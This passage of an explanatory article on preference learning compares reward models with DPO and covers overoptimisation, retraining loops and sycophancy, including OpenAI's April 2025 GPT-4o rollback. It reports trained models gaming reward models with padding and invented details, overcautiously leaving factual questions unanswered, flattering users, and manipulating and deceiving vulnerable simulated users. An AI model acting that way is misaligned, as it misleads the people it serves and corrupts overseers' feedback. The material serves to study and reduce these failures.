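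An implicit reward can therefore be accurate even when good responses are hard to write. The experiment is weaker evidence about which approach produces the better policy, because the model that judged routes so well was useless at writing them. Reinforcement learning would also struggle here, because a policy that never writes a valid route never receives the higher score.

### Why implicit rewards can fail on paraphrases

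Razin and colleagues derive a different explanation from how a gradient step changes each kind of score. It is easiest to follow when every response is one word. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No" in the training data, and the test compares "Sure" with "Never".

A reward model computes its score from a hidden state, so if "Sure" and "Yes" produce similar hidden states, a training step that raises the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". DPO's loss instead depends on the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and in the output layer only the weights for those two words affect this difference. If the layers below stay fixed, training on this pair doesn't change the difference between the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never", so their implicit rewards remain equal.

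Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50% on pairs of words absent from the training data. A reward model can rank the same pairs correctly if the hidden states reflect the words' meanings.

Results can be worse than chance with longer responses. Making one word more likely at some point in a response makes the other plausible words there less likely, and these are often synonyms. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response and raise that of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

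To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained four language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models still got 100% right, while the implicit rewards got about 2%. The test is extreme because every prompt used the same eight responses, so a model could learn to rank them by their words alone.

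Razin and colleagues got less extreme results in more realistic experiments, in which they trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Reward models were usually more accurate than implicit rewards, both on the ordinary test set and when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, subjects that differed more from the training data, implicit rewards did about as well or better.

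Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models predicted preferences best on held-out comparisons of summaries, followed by implicit rewards without a reference model and then DPO's implicit rewards. The order was the same when each kind of model picked the best of many new summaries. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a reward model was better at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses.

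Zhang and colleagues suggest that implicit rewards are also more prone than reward models to memorising labels. They assigned the winner of each training pair at random and trained on the data for three passes. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, while the reward model's stayed near the level of random guessing. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the reward model's final layer has about 2,000 weights, while the policy's output layer has about 103 million.

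Both models also trained the large network below the final layer, so the difference in that layer doesn't establish how much each could memorise. InstructGPT's reward models did overfit when they trained for several passes over the data. An implicit reward adds up changes across every token in a response, so the same learning rate may move it much faster than a single score. The experiment is evidence that DPO memorises more readily under these settings, but it is weaker evidence that reward models can't memorise.

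### When one model is too limited

The approaches can differ even with unlimited labels and exact training if one of the models is too small or too restricted. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the policies by their true average score minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
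| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Both approaches are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If both models are limited in exactly the same way, the bottom-right case becomes a tie.

DPO has an advantage when the reward model is weak because it doesn't use one. The reason it has a disadvantage when the policy is weak is less obvious. Suppose a policy can write a warm or a blunt reply, but is too small to distinguish two kinds of prompt, so it has to write the warm reply equally often for both. The first kind makes up a third of prompts, and the warm reply's true score there is 4 points above the blunt one's. On the second kind, it is 1.5 points below. The reference model writes each reply half the time, and β is 1.

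With an accurate reward model, RLHF responds to the average score gap, which is 0.33 in favour of the warm reply, and the policy writes that reply 58% of the time. DPO fits the average preference probability. About 98% of people prefer the warm reply on the first kind of prompt but only 18% on the second. The average is 45%, so the DPO policy writes the warm reply that often. RLHF does better on the objective, which takes the size of each gap into account. A developer who only wanted to win the most comparisons would have reason to prefer DPO's policy here.

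*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also treats DPO as a compromise among the implicit rewards a policy can express, where each response pair's influence depends on how often it appears in the data.

Shi and colleagues also study a version of online DPO that gets true preference labels for the policy's new responses. They prove that it may not close the gap when the policy is too limited. When the policy and the reward model have the same limits, it can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because the labels concentrate on responses the policy is likely to write. This comparison changes the data as well as the method, since the reward model in the theory trains only on responses from the reference model. Retraining the reward model on new labels would remove some of that advantage.

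Shi and colleagues argue that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model, for much the same reason as in the joke example. The policy has to represent how well every partial response is likely to turn out, which depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences. DPO may therefore have no advantage even when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was.

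Experiments tested the theory on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using safety data, with another model's scores as the true reward. The weak policy had the first half of its layers frozen, and the weak reward model had only its last block and final layer trained. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak or when both were. The strong reward model was the same model that supplied the true reward, so RLHF had perfect scores, which no developer has for human preferences.

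### How many labels each approach needs

Shi and colleagues also compare the approaches theoretically when labels are limited but both models are adequate. They construct a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d known features. A method that searches for the best small set of features can learn the reward with a squared error roughly proportional to k ln d / n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO's error can't shrink faster than d / n, because the best policy depends on many features even when the reward depends on few.

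One cited estimate is that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features matter for a new preference task. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constant factors, this would reduce the error by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.9, which is a useful but not dramatic improvement.

The proof also supports ordinary reward models less than it first appears to. Searching through every small set of features is impractical when there are thousands. A computationally efficient alternative has a weaker guarantee, with error at most proportional to √(k ln d / n). Shi and colleagues prove DPO's limit when n is at least roughly d², or about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. In that range, the efficient method's guarantee is no better than DPO's limit.

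In a more directly relevant experiment, they trained GPT-2 models on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either general quality or safety. As the number of comparisons fell, ordinary reward models increasingly outperformed DPO's implicit rewards.

Earlier theory by Nika and colleagues (2024) suggests a different trade-off. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, DPO's error is proportional to p/n, where p is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of comparisons, while RLHF's is proportional to √(r/n), where r is the number of reward parameters. RLHF therefore benefits from a small reward model, while DPO's error falls faster as comparisons increase. That analysis uses linear models and excludes the KL penalty from its final measure, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

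### Earlier comparisons with PPO

The quality of the reward model helps explain why early comparisons disagreed. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO beat PPO in one test with a reward model based on GPT-2 Large, which Shi and colleagues consider relatively weak. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that PPO could beat DPO on Tülu 2 models when the reward model was good. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tested Llama models on safety and programming tasks and found that reinforcement learning had an advantage when the reward signal was perfect.

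The last result used a perfect signal, which has none of the errors of a learned reward model, so it mainly supports reinforcement learning where developers can check answers exactly. PPO also trains on fresh responses, which ordinary DPO does not, so a win over DPO doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having a separate reward model.

The newer experiments are better controlled but small. Swamy, Shi and Zhang and their colleagues trained policies with at most 8 billion parameters and used other models to judge most of the results. Asghari and colleagues also relied on a simulated judge for their result against direct training. These experiments don't establish how large the difference would be for a leading model with human judges.

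### The case for direct methods

Direct methods are much simpler to run. PPO usually involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network, which estimates the score the policy can expect. If each has 8 billion parameters and each parameter takes two bytes, their weights alone occupy 64 gigabytes. DPO needs 32 gigabytes for the policy and reference model, or 16 if developers compute the reference probabilities in advance. Each network being trained needs additional memory, and PPO trains two, the policy and the value network. Some newer algorithms omit the value network, which reduces the difference.

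Because DPO's dataset is fixed, developers can also repeat a run on the same responses, which makes it easier to see why a result changed. Zhang and colleagues describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to details of its implementation, with many settings to adjust. In their small experiment, DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O 1.55 hours and iterative DPO 2.67 hours on the same hardware. A team with a fixed budget could use the time DPO saves to tune its settings or try more datasets.

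Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning DPO, and their version scored significantly higher than those in earlier papers. Some published advantages of reward models may therefore come from poorly tuned DPO baselines, although a gap of at least 10 points remained after this tuning.

A reward model can also make results worse. Its mistakes can become training labels, as happened when 45% of the original labels were wrong, and a reward model that is too limited can fail to capture preferences that the policy could have learned. DPO avoids both problems, though it still learns from mistakes in the original labels.

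### Choosing between them

A separate reward model is most likely to be worth training when labels are scarce, responses are long and varied, and developers can sample from the policy repeatedly. The same reward model can also score responses from several policies, or choose among a policy's answers after that policy has been trained. DPO is a better choice when memory is limited, the dataset already covers the responses the policy will write, or the labels are too unreliable to train a good reward model. Distillation suits a team that can train a reward model but can't keep generating responses.

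Developers can partly test whether a separate reward model is worth using before committing to a full training loop. They can train a DPO policy and a reward model on the same labels, collect a few hundred new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, and count how many the policy's implicit reward and the reward model each predict correctly. A round of training on the reward model's labels is a reasonable next step if that model is clearly more accurate, but using it as a labeller has little benefit if it is no more accurate.

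## What goes wrong when a language model is optimised against predicted preferences?

A response can get a high predicted score because people would like it or because the reward model overestimates it. Training a language model to raise the predicted score makes both kinds more common. Overoptimisation begins when the overestimated responses increase faster than the good ones.

### Choosing a high score also chooses an error

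Suppose each predicted score is the true score plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A system samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. On average, that score is 2.5 above the policy's mean, but the true score is only 1.25 above it. The other 1.25 is error, even though the errors average zero across all responses. Under these assumptions, the real share of a predicted gain is

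Var(true score) / ( Var(true score) + Var(error) )

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove this formula and point out that such errors can't make a policy worse. The true score would keep rising, but more slowly than the predicted score. It would fall only if there were other kinds of error, such as large overestimates of the scores of unusual responses.

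Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of responses exactly right, and their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 0.1% are padded answers with a true score of −2 and a predicted score of 5. The table shows the average scores of the response the system picks.

| Responses sampled | Chance of at least one padded answer | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
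| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem, because only about two in 1,000 held-out comparisons would contain a padded answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

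### The curves measured in 2022

Like Wolf and colleagues later, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" model in place of people, in their case InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they trained a policy against one of these smaller models, the gold model's score for the policy's responses rose and then fell.

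They described the gold score, R, with two formulas. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants:

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β ln d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it peak earlier and lower. For best-of-N sampling, the peak comes at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when the KL divergence was 6.25, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 would reduce the gold score to about 1.20.

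The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

Individual prompts follow the average curve only loosely. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These were some of the responses with the highest predicted score as the number of samples grew:

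| Responses sampled | Highest-scoring answer | Predicted score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The system picked the right answer from ten responses, but picked a wrong one when it had more to choose from. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so even the "true" scores in these experiments contain mistakes.

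Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and training on more comparisons also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons only lowered the validation loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

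Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If users favour flattery in their feedback, for instance, a reward model can predict the labels perfectly and training against it can still produce a worse policy.

### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct methods overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, identity preference optimisation and SLiC, a direct method whose loss reaches zero once the implicit rewards differ by a set margin. For each method, they tried seven penalty weights and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

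Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. Many policies with weak penalties did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with identity preference optimisation showed little or no decline. The larger model's result is consistent with that method's loss, which has a finite target.

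The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the match doesn't establish that the same mechanism is responsible. A direct method never scores new responses during training, so its decline may come from the policy drifting towards responses outside the dataset.

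Developers can't rely on the usual training measures to spot the decline. For policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences. A drop in the probability of the chosen responses wasn't a clear warning either, because win rates initially improved as that probability fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as a problem shared by reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished responses.

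### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty can stop a policy before its gold score starts to fall, but it may not raise the highest score the policy can reach. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score regardless of the penalty's weight, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

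In more recent experiments, a penalty held the policy near its peak gold score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, with a penalty weight of 0.005. They used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, and it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run, it stopped improving at step 370 while the predicted score kept rising. Across the four combinations of policy and reward model, 41% to 66% of the final predicted gain had no matching gain in the gold score.

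The penalty had prevented most of the harm, but the later training was wasted. Developers could not have seen this from the predicted score, so they need outside judgements to decide when to stop. With 400 comparisons between an old and a new version of the policy, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a win rate of 40% from 50% fairly reliably, but not one of 49%.

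The best stopping point also depends on how many comparisons trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true score for a simplified problem with independent, normally distributed scores:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Once the KL divergence exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the reward model doesn't have enough data to support further gains. Here M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the threshold from 7.1 to 13.3 and the maximum gain by only 37%.

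Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, ln M itself fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained random errors. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training new policies, so the recommended divergence may not apply directly to reinforcement learning. The theory explains why gains reach a ceiling, but not why they later reverse.

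### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them can help identify responses that one of them overrates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared averaging the scores with two more cautious methods: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

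Suppose four of five models score a padded answer 3 and the fifth scores it −2, while all five score a plainer answer 1. The padded answer has the higher average, 2 against 1. A cautious rule that ranks answers by their lowest score picks the plainer answer, 1 against −2. So does one that subtracts half the variance from the average, 1 against 0.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Averaging did not prevent overoptimisation when the data were mislabelled. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the policy's final score. With a single reward model,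 eliminating the decline required a penalty of 0.2, which did noticeably lower the final score.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained a policy on the lower score from two reward models based on different language models. Two judges preferred its responses to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when it trained against one reward model. A KL penalty already prevented a collapse in their ordinary training, so the second reward model had less to fix. Neither reward model could check facts, and taking the lower score doesn't help when both overestimate the same response.

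### What the policy learns to exploit

Wang and colleagues traced some of the unsupported gains to the formatting and length of responses. Formatting such as lists accounted for 35% of these gains in one combination of policy and reward model. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of them, depending on the combination.

Other effects appeared only in targeted tests. The researchers asked the policies questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Before reinforcement learning, the two policies invented details in 83% and 95% of their answers. After training against a Qwen-based reward model, which gave high scores to confident details, they did so in 97% and 100%. Policies trained against a Llama-based reward model invented far fewer details but often avoided answering. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training,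 and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Both reward models had been trained on data from the same pool and had 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

Penalising one unwanted habit can strengthen another. Wang and colleagues' length penalty kept responses short but lowered the win rate from 66.6% to 60.4%. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with DPO, a length penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such corrections push the policy towards other features correlated with the penalised one. In its language model example, the policy's confidence and accuracy changed only when training included the penalty. The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the problem to another feature, because the policy's new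 responses may differ from those in the test.

Training the reward model on more comparisons had a clearer benefit. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses, the unsupported share of the predicted gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

They also tested occasional checks during reinforcement learning. For a checked response, the training program replaced the reward model's predicted score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the prediction had been too high by more than a set amount. The penalty was inversely proportional to the frequency of random checks. Checking 2% of responses at random, with large penalties, raised the win rate only from 66.6% to 67.2%, while checking 20% with small penalties raised it to 71.4%. The large penalties produced extreme training signals, so a few responses dominated each update.

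A targeted rule checked responses when two reward models disagreed strongly. It reached 73.1% with fewer than half as many checks as the 20% rule. However, the share of responses it checked rose during training, from an intended 5% to 8.2%.

A run contained about 307,000 responses, so checking 20% of them meant about 61,000 gold scores, which would be impractical for people to provide. The method is more realistic when a slower, more accurate model does the checking, but the policy could then learn to exploit that model's errors.

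### How retraining can fail

Fresh labels can correct mistakes that the policy has started to exploit. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of k rounds that each cover an equal part of the total distance d. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R(d) = d · (α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term is the gain from repeated retraining. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This fits the diminishing returns in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. By this formula, retraining corrects only for the errors that β describes and doesn't recover the part of the predicted gain that comes from selecting random errors.

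The policy influences what each new reward model learns, but the formula assumes that every new reward model predicts equally well. Gauthier and colleagues analyse the resulting loop, in which the reward model overestimates some responses, the policy produces more of them, and developers retrain the reward model on comparisons that contain them. The new labels may correct those scores, but if the reward model has too little capacity or has lost its older data, the correction can create errors elsewhere. The policy then moves towards the newly overestimated responses. They call this cycle alignment collapse when it keeps the policy away from what people want.

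Ordinary training doesn't account for this influence. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's objective, its average score minus the KL penalty, and let φ*(θ) be the reward-model parameters after retraining on the policy's responses. The full effect of a small change in the policy is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the effect of the change with the reward model held fixed, and ordinary training uses only this term. The missing term is the change in the retrained reward model multiplied by the effect of that change on the policy's objective. In the earlier answer-length example, the policy's 600-word answers led to a retrained reward model that penalised length. With the missing term, training would account for this reversal before the policy produced the long answers.

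### A correction for the policy's influence

The missing term is equivalent to adding a quantity to the score of each response:

adjusted score = r_φ*(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

The vector I(x, y) describes how the retrained parameters would move if response y became slightly more common in the comparisons. The vector ḡ describes how each parameter affects the policy's average score. The angle brackets mean that we multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. The sum is positive if including the response would raise the policy's average score under the retrained model.

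For pairwise comparisons, I(x, y) is proportional to P* − P_φ, the true preference probability minus the predicted one. So if the reward model can match P* on every pair, the missing term is zero, apart from any effect of regularisation. A reward model with too little capacity can't match P* on every pair, and the policy can influence the reward model through the remaining errors.

The full term doesn't guarantee a better policy, because it still aims for a high score from the retrained model. A response could earn a bonus by making that model too generous to the policy's other responses. It is also too expensive to compute for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues' practical correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), considers only how training on a response would change its own score:

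correction = −[ P_φ(y ≻ y′ | x) − P*(y ≻ y′ | x) ] · ⟨∇_φ r_φ(x, y), ∇_φ Δ⟩

Here y′ is a comparison response and Δ is the score gap between y and y′. If the reward model predicts that 90% of people will prefer y but only 60% do, the quantity in square brackets is 0.3. The other factor is usually positive, so the correction lowers the score of y. If the reward model underestimates a response, the correction raises its score.

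Developers don't know P* for new responses, so a "lookahead" version estimates the reward model's error from its latest update. If the update narrowed the score gap, the method treats the response as overrated and lowers its score. In the paper's language model experiment, this estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

That experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. The language model Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers to all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs.

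| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The larger gain is hard to attribute to foresight, because that version used the true preferences when choosing among the eight responses, while ordinary training did not. A fairer test would give ordinary training the same information. The lookahead version had no such advantage, but its result is weak. Its win rate is 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and the reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both results come from a single random seed.

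The "true preferences" also had little to do with truth, because they came from a frozen copy of the Llama model that scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text. The researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which limited how far training could correct the model's errors and may have made collapse more likely. All the reported comparisons were between trained policies, so they don't show whether ordinary training made the policy worse than it was at the start.

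A smaller simulation with a known true score shows more clearly when collapse happens. Ordinary training stayed far from the best policy when the reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units. Increasing each layer to 256 units largely solved the problem. Ordinary training also approached the best policy when the small network learned from all past data instead of at most the latest 500 samples. Developers who suspect this kind of collapse can therefore try using a larger reward model and training it on all past comparisons before changing how they train the policy.

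## What does the second model learn when its data come from users?

A reward model trained on users' feedback learns to predict which responses users approve of when they read them. Paid labellers also say which responses they prefer, but a developer can instruct them to check facts or to mark down a response that goes along with a user's mistake. Users follow no such instructions, although they know what they wanted from their question, which a labeller has to guess.

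| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paid labeller | A choice between responses to one prompt, under instructions | Whether the person who asked would agree |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One user's verdict on one response | Any rival response, and the views of users who don't click |
| User's choice between two answers | The preference of the person who asked | The reason, and whether either answer was correct |
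| Vote on a public leaderboard | A preference between two responses, usually from different models | Whether the voter needed the answer or was just testing the models |

The Bradley–Terry loss requires comparisons, so it doesn't apply directly to a thumbs-up on a single response. Developers can instead train a model to predict the chance that a response gets a thumbs-up. But users choose whether to click, so two replies that satisfy equally many people can get different approval rates. Suppose 1,000 users read the warm reply to the panicking presenter, another 1,000 read the blunt one, and 70% of each group are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, each reply gets 14. If 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down on the blunt reply but only 1% do so on the warm one, the blunt reply gets 15 thumbs-down and the warm reply gets three. The warm reply then has 82% approval and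 the blunt one 48%.

All four sources usually record a judgement before anyone has acted on the advice. The presenter won't know until the next day whether the reply helped.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval through flattery or unwarranted agreement. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

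OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

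For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.15 towards the flattering reply. The frank reply stays ahead after any one or two of the changes, but all three put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05.

OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and reports no comparison of training runs with and without the new signal, so it is unknown how much the signal contributed. It also calls the signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but reports no measurement of the benefit.

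The update's results on fixed sets of prompts looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. These included thumbs-up clicks and choices between answers, so the trial measured much the same approval that training had rewarded and was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased users too much.

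The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models before release. A shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it does not explain how to measure that satisfaction. Frequent use would be a doubtful measure, since someone may return every day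 because the model helps them or because they have come to depend on its reassurance.

### How strongly feedback favours agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found a similar tendency in paid labellers' choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they also tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which praised a text more when the user claimed to like it and sometimes gave up correct answers when the user questioned them.

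To look for a cause of sycophancy, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF by 23 features, then predicted from those features which response the crowdworkers had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

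The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a correction with a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the agreeable response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These tests were demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to select each agreeable response from 4,096 attempts.

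Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, but best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced two forms. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model was not its only source. When Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation, the reward model selected less sycophantic responses. It could therefore distinguish truthful from sycophantic responses to some extent, but its ordinary scores did not penalise agreement enough.

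User feedback can reward worse behaviour than agreeing with the user, including manipulation and deception. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users who responded to this with positive feedback. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and the models behaved appropriately with everyone else. The manipulation would therefore have little effect on measures of average behaviour, and a tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The simulation shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so with real users.

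*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates unwarranted agreement from ordinary agreement by using a language model to judge whether users' claims are valid and how far each response agrees with them. It compares crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF, users' votes on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Each margin below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

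| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the margin was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Of the three datasets, only Chatbot Arena records the votes of people using the models for their own purposes, so the difference is a reason for caution about user feedback. But it could also come from the different prompts and responses in the datasets. Some categories may have little more than 100 comparisons, which would make their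 margins imprecise.

Training can greatly amplify a weak preference. When two Chatbot Arena responses differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. A reward model that matched this rate would score the more agreeable response 0.36 higher. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the policy that maximises the training objective would multiply the odds of that response by about 36. If the reference model gave it 10% of the time, the trained policy would do so 80% of the time. This calculation attributes the whole preference to agreeableness, although agreeable responses may also win for other reasons.

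Users may also approve of responses that harm them. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which sycophantic models made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. The same people trusted these models more and rated their quality higher.

Replacing users with an AI judge may not help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement, although the instructions had not mentioned it. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, small Llama models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The difference was small, and the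 researchers had chosen the 20 values because these were likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

### One score for people who disagree

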